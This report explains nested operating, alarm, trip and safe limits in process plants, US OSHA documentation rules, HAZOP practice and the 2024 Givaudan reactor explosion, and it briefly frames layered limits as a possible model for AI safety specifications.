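# Layered operating, alarm and trip limits in process plants, and their use as a model for AI safety

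## What limits does a process plant set, and how do they nest?

Process plants are industrial sites, such as oil refineries, chemical works and fuel depots, that store or transform materials in vessels and pipes. Many of their accidents begin when a reactor gets too hot, a tank gets too full, a flow drops too low, or some other quantity leaves its proper range. Engineers call these measured quantities process variables, and the usual ones are temperature, pressure, level, flow and composition. They set several nested limits on each variable that matters to safety. The innermost limit marks the edge of routine production. The next triggers an alarm, which calls for a person to act, and the one after that triggers a trip, which shuts equipment down automatically. The outermost limit is the value beyond which operation is unsafe.

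The arrangement interests AI safety researchers because it combines warning, correction and forced shutdown in one specification, with a number for each. A safety specification for an AI system, which states precisely which outcomes or states the system must avoid, might take the same form. Its success would depend largely on whether measurable signs appear before AI failures cause harm.

### What acts at each limit

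A control loop corrects the small disturbances of ordinary running, usually without anyone having to intervene. Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop*, a teaching page on process control, uses home heating as an example. A sensor measures the temperature of the house. The controller subtracts that reading (PV, for process variable) from the temperature the occupants want (SP, for set point) to get an error, e(t) = SP − PV. If the error is positive, the house is too cold and the controller opens the fuel valve; if it is negative, the controller closes the valve. A loop that cools a reactor works the same way, opening a coolant valve when the reading is too high.

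An alarm relies on a human operator to respond. exida's *Alarm Management*, a page from a safety consultancy, explains the definition in the industry standard ISA-18.2 phrase by phrase. The operator must be able to hear or see the signal, it must indicate a malfunction or other abnormal condition, and the condition must need a timely response. Much of what appears on a control-room screen does not meet this definition. A limit that only writes a log entry is not an alarm, nor is a message for a maintenance technician or a notice that a pump has stopped on schedule. The shorter definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, does not mention a response. The ISA-18.2 definition suits nested limits better, because an alarm that nobody can act on adds no protection between normal operation and the trip.

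A trip does not depend on the operator. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a tripping system as one that detects when a variable has passed a set point and acts in time to bring the equipment to a safe state. The action may be passive, such as cutting the power or isolating a section of plant, or active, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. Active measures work only if the water, air or electricity they need is still available. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless the plant can justify them. HSE uses "interlock" for a different device, which blocks an operator or a controller from taking a hazardous action and releases by itself. American documents often use "interlock" for trips as well.

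The hardware behind a trip is usually a safety instrumented system. The glossary of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, describes this as a separate and independent set of sensors, logic and final elements (the valves or switches that physically act on the process). The separation matters because if the control loop, the alarm and the trip all relied on one sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, all three would fail together.

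A relief valve needs no instruments. In the common design, a spring holds it shut until the pressure of the fluid forces it open. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Overpressure Protection Evaluation Guide* (2025) gives an example. A gas cylinder at 2,265 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) feeds a system through a regulator, which keeps the pressure at or below 40 psig. The system's maximum allowable working pressure is 50 psig. If the regulator fails fully open, the full cylinder pressure reaches the system, so the system needs a relief valve.

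Relief valves protect a rating called the maximum allowable working pressure. For piping, the American Petroleum Institute defines this as the highest internal pressure allowed in continued operation, under the worst combination of pressure and temperature that the designers expect in service. IADC's *Maximum Allowable Working Pressure (MAWP)* reproduces the definition. Vessels have an equivalent rating, and in neither case is it the pressure at which the metal bursts. A US rule for marine piping in the eCFR, the online federal code, requires a relief valve to be set no higher than this rating and to have enough capacity to stop the pressure from rising more than 20 per cent above it. The pressure may therefore exceed the rating while the valve discharges. The discharge can also be hazardous if the fluid is toxic or flammable.

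### From the normal range outward

The running example is an invented reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Its normal operating range is 100 to 120 °C, its alarm is at 136 °C, its trip is at 143 °C and its safe limit is 150 °C. These numbers are illustrative, and a later section derives the spacing between them. The normal range matches the one that Jim Klein and Jim Thompson, two process safety consultants, use to explain zones of operation in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*.

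Between 100 and 120 °C, the control loop regulates the reactor's temperature. The upper end of this range, 120 °C, is an operating limit. Exceeding it is not necessarily dangerous, and at 122 °C the reactor may only be making a poorer product. *Operating Limits*, a definition from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), ties such limits mainly to product quality and efficient operation, though they may also include safety limits.

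Above 120 °C the reactor is in what Klein and Thompson call the response zone, where the control system, the operators or both try to bring the variable back. The loop opens the coolant valve further. An operator who notices the trend may start looking for a cause, such as a partly blocked coolant line or a feed that is running too fast. At 136 °C the alarm sounds, and the operator must look for the cause. Some companies put an alarm on the operating limit itself. This reactor's designers set it further out, which gives the loop room to recover unaided and spares the operator many needless alarms, but leaves less time once an alarm sounds. Klein and Thompson warn that the time available in the response zone may be very short.

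At 143 °C the trip closes the feed valve and starts emergency cooling. The temperature will still rise past 143 °C, because valves take time to move and the material already in the vessel goes on reacting. The seven degrees between the trip and the safe limit allow for that rise. The alarm response and the trip must both fit within the process safety time, which is the time from a failure, such as loss of coolant, to the hazardous event if no protection acts. If the trip fails and the reaction runs away, the pressure will probably rise too, and a relief valve may open. That valve responds to pressure, so it is a separate backup to the temperature limits.

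What happens above 150 °C depends on the equipment and the chemistry. Klein and Thompson allow for a buffer zone in some processes between the safe limit and the worst consequences, but in many others harm becomes possible at the safe limit itself. Fuel tanks can fall into either group. After the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, a British fuel depot, the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009) worked through the limits for several example tanks in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. One has a shell 20 m high and an internal roof that floats on the fuel. As the tank fills, this roof strikes a stiffening bar before the fuel reaches the top of the shell. The group therefore set the overfill level at 19.5 m, which leaves no buffer because the roof is damaged at exactly that height. Another tank of the same height has no floating roof, and fuel would escape only through a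 fitting in the fixed roof above the shell. The group still treated the top of the shell as the overfill level, partly because this adds a safety margin, so this tank has a buffer between the overfill level and the height at which fuel would escape.

The first tank's limits line up with the reactor's as follows.

| Limit | Fuel tank, level in metres | Invented reactor, °C | What acts there |
|---|---|---|---|
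| Top of normal range | 19.02 | 120 | Control system, with operators |
| Alarm | 19.22 | 136 | Operator |
| Trip | 19.42 | 143 | Automatic protection system |
| Safe limit | 19.50 | 150 | Beyond this point, only a buffer or a relief device, if there is one |

The levels for the tank all fit within less than half a metre. The group wanted the normal fill level close to the alarm, to use the tank's capacity, but far enough below it that a surge in the liquid or thermal expansion would not set the alarm off. Plants also leave layers out. A third tank in the same guidance has no trip, so people have to stop the transfer themselves. Its outermost setting is a second alarm, 0.4 m below the overfill level.

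### One-sided limits, and limits a plant may exceed for a time

Many variables are dangerous in only one direction. A tank's level needs an upper safe limit because the tank can overflow, while an empty tank may be only an inconvenience. The flow of oil through furnace tubes is dangerous when it is too low, because the oil carries heat away and the tubes overheat without it. Chemical Processing advises addressing both directions in the plant's records and writing "not applicable" where no limit exists. A blank cell could mean that no limit is necessary or that somebody forgot it. The invented reactor has an alarm, a trip and a safe limit on its hot side only. Some real reactors are also hazardous when cold, because unreacted material can build up and then react all at once.

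Plants also set limits for reasons other than safety. Blume (2021), in *2021 AFPM Summit Virtual Edition*, reported that a panel of refinery engineers and suppliers listed product quality, environmental protection and equipment reliability among their other reasons. Nicole Birchall of Marathon Petroleum told the panel that a refinery sometimes runs outside its reliability limits, and that someone then has to decide whether to allow it and for how long. Ogle and Walters (2021), in *Writing in the Margins*, compare normal operating limits to the margins of a page, into which a process may occasionally stray, and argue that plants need to know where it can do so temporarily. A process may not stray past a safe limit, even for a short time. People reading a plant's tables therefore need to know which sort of limit each number is, and the industry's most common label makes that unnecessarily hard.

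### The trouble with "safe operating limit"

Companies often use the phrase "safe operating limit" but disagree about what it means. The CCPS glossary defines "safe upper and lower limits" as the design limits of the equipment. It bases "safe operating limits" on those design limits combined with the dynamics of the process, which presumably puts them somewhat inside the design limits when a variable moves fast. Inter Pipeline, a Canadian company, ties the term more closely to the equipment. Its *Safe Operating Limits / Integrity Operating Windows* defines a safe operating limit as the maximum or minimum allowable value for a piece of equipment, usually based on the mechanical design or an assessment of the equipment's present condition.

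Other organisations define the term by what people must do. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes Marathon's two kinds of limit in its report on a 2023 furnace fire at the company's refinery in Martinez, California. Operators troubleshoot at a normal operating limit, but at a not-to-exceed limit they must stop all troubleshooting and begin prescribed actions at once. CSB (2025) treats "safe operating limit" as another name for a not-to-exceed limit.

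North West Redwater Partnership, which operates the Sturgeon Refinery in Alberta, starts from much the same idea in *Safe Operating Limits*. Its engineers began with HAZOPs (hazard and operability studies, in which a team asks what each deviation could cause) and looked for the limit tied to the main safeguard against a serious release. The limits they found mostly coincide with relief-valve settings, trip points and the outer alarms that require operator action. The company found more of them than it had expected, from 74 in one unit to 181 in another.

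The invented reactor's "safe operating limit" could therefore be 150 °C at one company, 143 °C at another and even 120 °C at a third. Stauffer, in *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S-O-L (Out of Luck)*, describes an exida survey that asked 150 functional safety practitioners which single piece of information mattered most in setting these limits. Fifty-one per cent chose either trip points and relief-valve settings or normal operating limits, rather than design constraints and other equipment limits. This is a consultancy's own poll and the exact share may not mean much, but a split of that size is hard to attribute to chance wording. The inconsistency matters because companies count breaches of these limits as an early warning of weak safety management. A peak of 145 °C would count as a breach at a plant with a limit of 143 °C but not at one with a limit of 150 °C. Stauffer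 and Chastain-Knight (2019), in the conference paper of the same title, see this inconsistency as a threat to the usefulness of the count.

The sections below therefore use "safe operating limit" only when reporting someone else's usage, and keep to these terms:

- **Operating limit:** the edge of the normal operating range, beyond which operators must correct the process. The reactor's upper one is 120 °C.
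- **Safe limit:** the value beyond which operation is considered unsafe, 150 °C in the reactor. The "safe upper and lower limits" that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants to document are safe limits.
- **Not-to-exceed limit:** a company limit at which troubleshooting ends and a prescribed action, such as shutdown, begins.
- **Margin:** the deliberate distance between one limit and the next. The reactor's margins, going outward from 120 °C, are 16, 7 and 7 degrees.
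- **Deviation:** any departure of a variable from its intended value or range. This is broader than the definition in CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, which covers only conditions outside design limits, safe operating limits or standard procedures.
- **Excursion:** a recorded instance of a variable passing one of its limits. A logged peak of 138 °C is an excursion past the reactor's operating limit and its alarm point, though not past its safe limit.

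## What does US law require plants to write down about their limits?

The terms "operating limit" and "safe limit" come from one federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, usually called the process safety management standard. OSHA issued it in 1992 after a series of chemical disasters. The notice that announced the rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), lists several, including the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people.

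The rule covers processes that contain at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It exempts flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks if the liquids stay below their boiling point without refrigeration, so it would not apply to many American fuel tanks like those at Buncefield. This report assumes that the rule covers the invented reactor.

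### Two kinds of limit in two documents

The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, puts the two kinds of limit in different documents. Safe limits go in the process safety information, a technical file that the employer must complete before analysing a process's hazards. Paragraph (d)(2)(i)(D) requires this file to include "safe upper and lower limits for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". Paragraph (d)(2)(i)(E) also requires an evaluation of the consequences of deviations, including the effects on employees' safety and health.

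Paragraph (f)(1)(ii) requires the written operating procedures to address the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps required to correct or avoid a deviation. For the reactor, 150 °C therefore goes in the technical file, and the range of 100 to 120 °C goes in the operators' procedures.

Plants must write down corrective steps only for the operating limits. The nearest equivalent for safe limits is paragraph (f)(1)(i)(D), under which the procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and make qualified operators responsible for it.

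One of the two duties comes partly from Congress. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, it ordered OSHA to issue a process safety standard that would, at a minimum, require procedures to include "operating limitations". OSHA's proposal, published four months earlier, already included safe limits, and the agency kept them almost unchanged in the final standard.

Some older plants had lost their original design data. OSHA first proposed to let processes dating from before 1980 work out the missing information from a hazard analysis. It then dropped the date, so any plant whose original information no longer exists may now do this. Some safe limits in use today were therefore reconstructed later rather than set by the original designers.

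### What the rule leaves to the plant

The rule does not prescribe alarm points, the number of protective layers or the size of margins. A plant could record 120 °C and 150 °C for the reactor, put nothing between them, and still satisfy both paragraphs on limits. The hazard analysis requirement would be harder to satisfy, because the analysis must address the controls on each hazard and what happens if they fail. Even there, the rule mentions alarms only as an example of an acceptable way to detect trouble early. Other paragraphs require the plant to describe its safety systems in the procedures and to maintain its alarms and interlocks, but give no settings for them.

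OSHA deliberately left numerical margins out of the rule. Its report on a programme of special inspections at chemical plants in the 1980s concluded that detailed specifications tend to lock in existing technology and may weaken employers' own safety efforts. The report instead recommended rules about how companies manage hazards. A single margin could hardly suit both a fast reaction and a refrigerated warehouse. The drawback is that the rule gives inspectors no figure to compare with a margin they think is too thin.

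Some numerical limits come from engineering codes. Paragraph (d)(3)(ii) requires the employer to document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), a directive to its inspectors, defines these as practices based on established codes, standards, technical reports and similar documents. Publishers of such codes include the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Petroleum Institute.

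Inspectors can base a citation on this duty. *Attachment B Citation Summaries*, a list of proposed citations from OSHA's refinery inspections up to June 2008, describes a heat exchanger with a working pressure of 150 psig and a relief valve set at 270 psig. Another exchanger had a maximum allowable working pressure of 480 psig and relief devices set at 540 and 600 psig. The inspectors cited both as departures from good engineering practice.

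The rule requires employers to correct equipment that is outside the acceptable limits in the process safety information. If a plant has not recorded those limits, the OSHA directive applies the limits of good engineering practice instead. The directive's examples of deficient equipment include a vessel running above its pressure and temperature limits, and equipment running with its alarm suppressed.

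This duty concerns equipment and how plants inspect and test it, so it applies more directly to relief valves and trip hardware than to the distance between an operating limit and an alarm, which is still largely the company's choice.

Appendix C to the rule, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, offers advice and creates no new duties. In it, OSHA expects only a qualitative estimate of the consequences of deviation, so a plant need not calculate how far a blast would reach. The agency advises that procedures cover pressure limits, temperature ranges, flow rates, what to do in an upset, and which alarms and instruments matter during one. The procedures should also distinguish the limits for startup from those for normal operation.

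In the appendix, OSHA describes the limits in the technical file as those beyond which operation would count as an upset, which may add to the confusion over terms. In the reactor, an upset begins at about 120 °C, well below the safe limit, so a company that followed this wording could record its operating limits where the rule requires safe limits.

### One row of a limits table

Plants usually set this out in tables, with a row for each variable. Klein and Thompson, writing in Chemical Processing, accept either separate tables for the two kinds of limit or one combined table in the operating procedures. Separate tables can become inconsistent as the equipment changes. A combined table avoids that, but a badly designed one leaves readers unsure whether a number is a safe limit, an operating limit or an alarm point.

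The table below shows a combined row for the reactor's temperature, turned on its side to fit the page, next to a bad version. The entries assume the reactor contains a toxic, flammable solvent.

| Entry | Complete version | Bad version | Basis in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Reactor temperature, °C | Temperature | (d)(2)(i)(D) and (f)(1)(ii) |
| Operating limits | Lower 100, upper 120 | "Limit: 120" | (f)(1)(ii) |
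| Safe limits | Lower: not applicable. Upper: 150 | Blank | (d)(2)(i)(D) |
| Consequence outside operating limits | Below 100: slow reaction, poor product. Above 120: poor product, and heat may build up faster than normal cooling removes it | "Process upset" | (f)(1)(ii)(A) |
| Consequence above safe limit | Equipment: runaway reaction; pressure may burst the vessel. People: burns, blast injuries and exposure to toxic vapour | "Lifts the relief valve" | (d)(2)(i)(E) |
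| Corrective steps | Below 100: check heating and feed. Above 120: check coolant flow and reduce feed. At 136: find the cause; stop the feed if the temperature keeps rising. At 143: confirm that the feed valve has closed and emergency cooling has started; if not, do both by hand. If still rising: begin emergency shutdown and clear the area | "Return to normal" | (f)(1)(ii)(B); shutdown conditions under (f)(1)(i)(D) |
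| Safeguard setpoints | Alarm 136, trip 143. Relief valve opens on pressure; its setting is in the pressure row | "See control system" | None; good practice |

"Lifts the relief valve" is a poor description of a consequence because it describes a safeguard working. The valve might stick or be too small for a runaway reaction, and the vessel could then burst. Someone deciding which deviations deserve the most attention would not learn about that danger from the entry. Klein and Thompson have the same objection to entries that stop at a high-pressure interlock.

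Complete documentation takes more effort than its length suggests. A large process may need hundreds of documented limits, and the consequence listed for going outside each one should agree with the hazard analysis.

### What auditors and inspectors find

Companies must audit their compliance every three years. By 2021, when Klein and Thompson wrote their article, plants that were running in 1992 had been through seven to nine audits, yet the two consultants still found the same five faults in limits tables:

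- Some plants have only one set of limits, often without making clear which kind they are. Others point to their alarm and relief-valve settings instead, although companies choose many alarm settings for quality or ease of operation.
- Tables omit important variables, sometimes even the temperature of a reactor. The people who compile them often work without looking at the hazard analysis. If a HAZOP found that high flow could cause a release, the table should have a flow limit. A safe limit of 100 psig also needs explaining if the relief valve opens at 150 psig.
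- The consequences column is blank, says only "process upset", or stops at a safeguard. Effects on people are often missing.
- Corrective steps cover only some of the operating limits, or are too vague.
- The table leaves out the points at which alarms, trips and relief valves act. Operators then find it harder to anticipate a safeguard, or to notice that one has failed.

The last of these departs from best practice but does not break the rule. Klein and Thompson rely on their own experience and give no counts, so their list cannot show how common each fault is.

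OSHA's inspectors had found most of the same faults more than a decade earlier. The agency launched its refinery programme in June 2007, two years after the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, where workers overfilled a tower during startup and 15 people died. According to the OSHA directive, refineries had had 36 fatal or catastrophic releases since May 1992, more than the next three industries combined.

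According to *Attachment B Citation Summaries*, one employer had not set safe pressures, temperatures or levels for three columns, or set out the consequences of exceeding them. The rule does not name level, but it introduces its list with the open-ended phrase "such items as", and the inspectors evidently took the list to include level. Another employer's procedure for critical variables lacked corrective steps, safe limits for the unit's equipment, and the points at which operators should switch from normal to emergency procedures. In a third case, the limits in the procedure did not match those on the control board.

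Some employers knew about the gaps. At one refinery, a 2003 hazard analysis recommended completing the limits tables for piping and vessels. This was one of a group of recommendations that the company did not fully resolve until August 2007.

These were proposed citations, which employers can contest. The list also does not give the number of refineries without such faults, so it is better evidence of how records of limits fail than of how often they fail.

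### Keeping the table current

A correct table goes out of date when the plant changes, so paragraph (l) of the rule requires a procedure called management of change. This procedure applies to changes in chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, except replacements that meet the original design specification.

Suppose the company wants to use a new catalyst in the reactor, and tests show that a dangerous side reaction now starts at 145 °C instead of 150 °C. Before making the switch, the company must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, the necessary changes to procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The safe limit falls to 145 °C, and the company must update the process safety information to match.

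The trip at 143 °C now has two degrees of margin instead of seven. The rule doesn't require the company to restore the old margin, but engineers reviewing the safety effects should notice the loss. They would probably lower the trip, and perhaps the alarm and the upper operating limit. The company would then have to revise the procedures and train the operators before starting the reactor with the new catalyst. A pre-startup safety review is a further check if the modification is large enough to change the process safety information.

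Several of the refinery citations involved employers who skipped these steps when making changes. One employer raised throughput beyond the original design rate without reviewing the hazards. Another revalidated a hazard analysis in 2006 using relief-system data from 1990, which may have been right at the time, when the unit ran at a lower rate. Small changes count too. Inspectors cited an employer that had added high and low alarms to temperature points without updating its drawings.

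In case a change is missed, the rule requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate, and to revalidate each hazard analysis at least every five years. The annual certification doesn't cover safe limits that appear only in the technical file, which is a practical argument for a combined table.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly changed its position on whether to close that gap in its parallel Risk Management Program, which has basically the same requirements for limits. It added an explicit duty to keep process safety information "up to date" in 2017, removed it as unnecessary in 2019, and restored it in 2024 for the programme tier that most resembles OSHA's rule. EPA's proposed *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (February 2026) would withdraw or soften many of the 2024 changes but keep this one. EPA regards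 the duty as continuous throughout the life of a process, and rejects the view of some in industry that it applies only when the five-year hazard analysis is due. None of the proposal's four items on safety information would change the limits that plants must record. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule before the end of the year.

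OSHA's own text is less likely to change soon. The agency had been revising the process safety standard, but J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported that it moved the revision to its list of long-term actions in 2025. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* reported that the revision was still on that list in the 2026 agenda, meaning OSHA expected to take no new regulatory action on it for at least 12 months.

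## Where do the limit values come from?

Filling in a limits table means choosing the variables and then finding a value for each limit. Many plants use a HAZOP to choose the variables, but Klein and Thompson note in Chemical Processing that hazard analyses typically don't contain the limit values. Those usually come from equipment ratings, design codes and chemical tests. A limit that a plant relies on can therefore be badly wrong even if the HAZOP was done carefully.

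### How a HAZOP works

The chemical company ICI developed the method in Britain in the 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guide, ICI had compared the design reviews used across the company and found that their quality depended too heavily on who was on the team. A HAZOP gives every team the same set of prompts.

The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), from the Australian state of New South Wales, suggests a team of about five to eight people. An independent chairperson leads it, and the members include the engineers who designed the process and its instruments, and preferably the manager who will run the plant. They work through these steps:

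1. The team divides the plant into sections small enough to discuss at once, such as one pipe or one vessel.
2. The process designer states the design intent, meaning what the section is for and the conditions it should run at.
3. The leader combines a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", with a parameter, such as flow or temperature. Each sensible pair describes a deviation.
4. The team looks for causes and drops the deviation if none is credible.
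5. For each credible cause, the team works out the consequence and lists the existing safeguards. It also asks whether the operators would notice the deviation.
6. If the safeguards look too weak, the team records an action and names the person responsible for it.

Some pairs are meaningless, such as "reverse temperature", whereas "reverse flow" in a coolant line could be serious. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that teams in the 1980s tended to work through every pair anyway. He recommends that the leader and the project's engineers agree beforehand on which pairs are useful.

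The design intent for the invented reactor is to keep the reacting mixture between 100 and 120 °C while coolant removes the heat. The table below has a row for each of three causes of "more temperature". In this example, the alarm shares a sensor with the control loop and the trip has its own.

| Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pump stops | Heat builds up and the reaction runs away. The vessel may burst, causing burns, blast injuries and exposure to toxic vapour | Alarm, trip, relief valve | Check that emergency cooling does not need the same pump or power supply |
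| Feed valve sticks open | The reaction releases heat faster than the coolant removes it, with the same result | Alarm, relief valve. The trip starts emergency cooling but cannot close the stuck valve | Consider a second shut-off valve |
| Control sensor reads low | The controller reduces cooling while the reactor overheats, with the same result | Trip, relief valve. The alarm stays silent | Give the alarm its own sensor |

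None of these entries contains a temperature. The team knows that the reactor needs an upper safe limit, because exceeding it could kill people, and that the alarm and trip need settings, but it doesn't know whether the runaway starts at 150 °C or 130 °C. A good team would record that question as another action, and someone would send samples to a laboratory. The team can also list the relief valve as a safeguard, but it needs a calculation to find out whether the valve is large enough.

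### From ratings and tests to a safe limit

Some limits come from the equipment. A vessel built to a design code has a maximum allowable working pressure at a stated temperature, and its seals and lining may have lower ratings. Others come from geometry, such as the height at which the floating roof of the Buncefield example tank hits a stiffening bar.

The chemistry may set a lower limit than the equipment does. HSE's *Reaction / Product testing* distinguishes losing control of the intended reaction from starting an undesired one, such as the decomposition of a chemical in the mixture. Either can happen at a temperature that the steel withstands easily.

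Laboratories look for these reactions with an adiabatic calorimeter, an instrument that lets almost no heat escape from a sample. It heats a small sealed sample in steps, waiting after each one to check whether the sample has begun to warm itself. Once self-heating begins, the oven around the sample matches its temperature as closely as possible, so the sample behaves much like the contents of a large reactor that has lost its cooling. The instrument records temperature and pressure until the reaction ends. Engineers use the results to set temperature limits and to calculate how large a relief valve must be.

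The measured temperature at which self-heating begins depends partly on the instrument. HSE's *Chemical reactor safety* explains that calorimeters that lose very little heat can detect a reaction at relatively low temperatures. A less sensitive test of the same mixture might give a higher temperature, making the mixture seem safer than it is.

The safe limit for temperature can be no higher than the lowest of the candidate values:

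T(safe) = min(T(vessel), T(seals), T(reaction))

Suppose the invented reactor's vessel is rated to 200 °C and its seals to 180 °C, and a dangerous side reaction starts at 150 °C. The safe limit is then 150 °C, but a company that checked only the vessel's nameplate would record 200 °C.

Finding the lowest value takes more than testing. Gibson (1987) called it an oversimplification to base the evaluation on a sequence of chemical tests, because the evaluation must also consider the operating conditions, the plant's design and the safety measures. For example, a laboratory can test only the mixtures that someone thinks to send it, and a plant may sometimes contain a different one.

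Many companies seem to work in a different order. In the exida survey described earlier, about half of the practitioners ranked trip points and relief-valve settings, or normal operating limits, above the equipment's own limits. This may partly reflect the confusion over terms. But a company that really derives its safe limit from its trip point is reasoning in a circle, because the trip point should be derived from the safe limit. If the trip point is too high, the safe limit will be too, and comparing the two will not reveal the mistake. A relief-valve setting is a better starting point for a pressure limit, because it is normally based on the vessel's rating, but it does not show when the contents will decompose.

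Stauffer's employer, exida, sells safety services, so it has an interest in showing that limits need attention. Still, it is plausible that many plants could not explain where their limit values came from. One remedy is to record the reason for each value. *Know Your Limits*, a paper about the chemical company Celanese, describes a review in which the company documented a technical basis for every safe operating limit it chose.

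### The Givaudan explosion

On 12 November 2024, a reactor burst at a caramel colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky. Two employees died and three were seriously injured. The Swiss company Givaudan had owned the factory since buying D.D. Williamson in December 2021. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) found that the sugar in the reactor had decomposed out of control.

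The factory's written safe operating limits for Reactor 6 were the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure and temperature, 75 psig and 355 °F (179 °C). On the day of the explosion, the recipe called for 12 psig and 300 °F (149 °C), both below those limits. CSB's tests showed that the sugar ingredient began to decompose above 267 °F (131 °C), inside the normal operating range. In a test of the full mixture, the largest heat-producing reaction began at 243 °F (117 °C). It raised the temperature of the sealed sample by 284 °F and the pressure to 1,509 psig.

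In ordinary batches, the reactor's vent kept the decomposition under control. Evaporating water carried heat out through the vent, and the carbon dioxide from the sugar escaped the same way. At 2:39 p.m., 18 minutes before the rupture, the vent valve closed. The control system commanded it to open, but it stayed shut, and CSB could not establish why.

Steam went on heating the reactor for about eight minutes, because the contents had not yet reached 300 °F. Cooling water came on at 305 °F. It slowed the temperature rise for a while, but then the reaction produced heat faster than the water could remove it. At 2:54 the pressure reached 75 psig and the emergency relief system opened, as designed. The pressure dipped and then climbed to 237 psig, more than three times the vessel's rating, before the vessel burst at 2:57. The relief valve's opening was about 4.2 square inches. According to CSB's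 modelling, it would have needed to be at least 16.7 square inches, about four times as large.

#### How the company missed the hazard

In 2003, an overheated caramel vessel burst at the same factory and killed a worker. CSB then recommended a procedure for evaluating hazards, and in 2008 D.D. Williamson carried out a HAZOP of the four reactors it had at the time. The team considered high pressure and listed failure of the vent valve as a possible cause, the same combination that destroyed Reactor 6 sixteen years later. It listed pressure relief as a safeguard but did not list sugar decomposition, the reaction that determined how large the relief system had to be.

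The HAZOP did lead to some testing. It recommended investigating the reaction between two other ingredients, and in 2012 D.D. Williamson tested the full recipe of the product that contained them. The sealed sample heated itself and produced a lot of gas. The company fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made this product. It did not find out which ingredient was responsible or test its other recipes.

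The engineering manager who led those tests left in 2017. When the company installed Reactor 6 in 2021, the design team did not know about the results and copied the relief system of Reactor 2, which still had the smaller valve. The company decided that a copy didn't need a hazard analysis. The sugar supplier's safety data sheet contained no warning about the decomposition, although the CSB found one in another supplier's sheet.

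The federal process safety rules did not apply because heated sugar meets none of their coverage criteria. Since 2002, CSB has been asking OSHA and EPA to cover additional reactive hazards.

#### What the written limits could and couldn't do

The factory's written instruction was to pull a fire alarm and evacuate if the reaction could not be controlled and the pressure approached the limit. CSB found that key employees knew neither the limits nor the required response. The company had records of operators signing off on the procedure, but it gave CSB no details of what the training covered. The factory had no alarm on either limit. When the pressure reached 75 psig, about three and a half minutes remained before the explosion, but people kept trying to find the fault. Two people died when a control room 40 feet from the reactor collapsed on them.

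By the time the pressure reached its limit, it was too late to save the reactor, but a signal to leave at that point could still have saved lives. CSB recommended that Givaudan's caramel plants add automatic alerts at these limits and train operators to respond to them.

More layers inside the written temperature limit would probably not have prevented the rupture. If the factory had set an alarm at 330 °F and a trip at 345 °F, both below the 355 °F limit, a trip that relied on cooling water would still have come too late. The water had been running since 305 °F and was not removing heat as fast as the reaction produced it. Engineers set the inner limits by measuring inward from the outermost one, so nested limits protect a plant only if the outermost one is correctly known.

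The factory routinely made this product above 267 °F with the vent open, so 267 °F was not necessarily the right safe limit. A temperature that was manageable with the vent open was dangerous with it closed, and a single temperature limit could not cover both cases. A much lower pressure limit would have helped. In the six earlier batches that CSB compared, the pressure never exceeded 12.5 psig at the same stage. On the day of the explosion, it had reached about 34 psig by 2:47, when the steam shut off. An automatic trip at, say, 20 psig would have shut off the steam sooner. That might not have stopped the reaction, but the steam would have added less heat and people would have had more time to leave.

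### HAZOP's weaknesses, and the replies to them

ICI wanted a method that depended less on the individuals taking part, but a HAZOP still relies on what its team knows. Feltoe (2013) warns that teams may identify causes and consequences using wrong assumptions about how the plant will operate. The usual remedy is to choose and prepare the team better. The NSW Department of Planning suggests adding a research chemist if the process is new, and Crawley wants members to read accident databases before they start. These measures help only when somebody has recorded the hazard. The CSB found few published references on sugar decomposing at high temperatures, so a laboratory test would have been a more reliable way to find that hazard.

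Crawley offers a rough model of how often a HAZOP misses something. Some problems come up twice, under different pairs of guide word and parameter. If the team finds such a problem with probability S on each occasion and misses it with probability F, the possible outcomes are:

S² + 2SF + F² = 1

The last term, F², is the chance of missing it both times. If F is 0.2, this is 0.04. The model assumes that the two misses are independent, which is doubtful when the team lacks the relevant knowledge. A team that doesn't know sugar can decompose will miss it under "more temperature" and again under "more pressure", so the second look adds almost nothing.

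Teams also tend to consider deviations one at a time, while accidents often involve several at once. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* lists multiple and compound deviations among the method's difficulties, along with chemical reactivity and the false sense of security an orderly procedure can create. Primatech sells HAZOP training and software, so it has little reason to exaggerate the method's faults, though it does offer to help with them. Checking every combination is impractical, since even a study with 67 deviations has 2,211 possible pairs.

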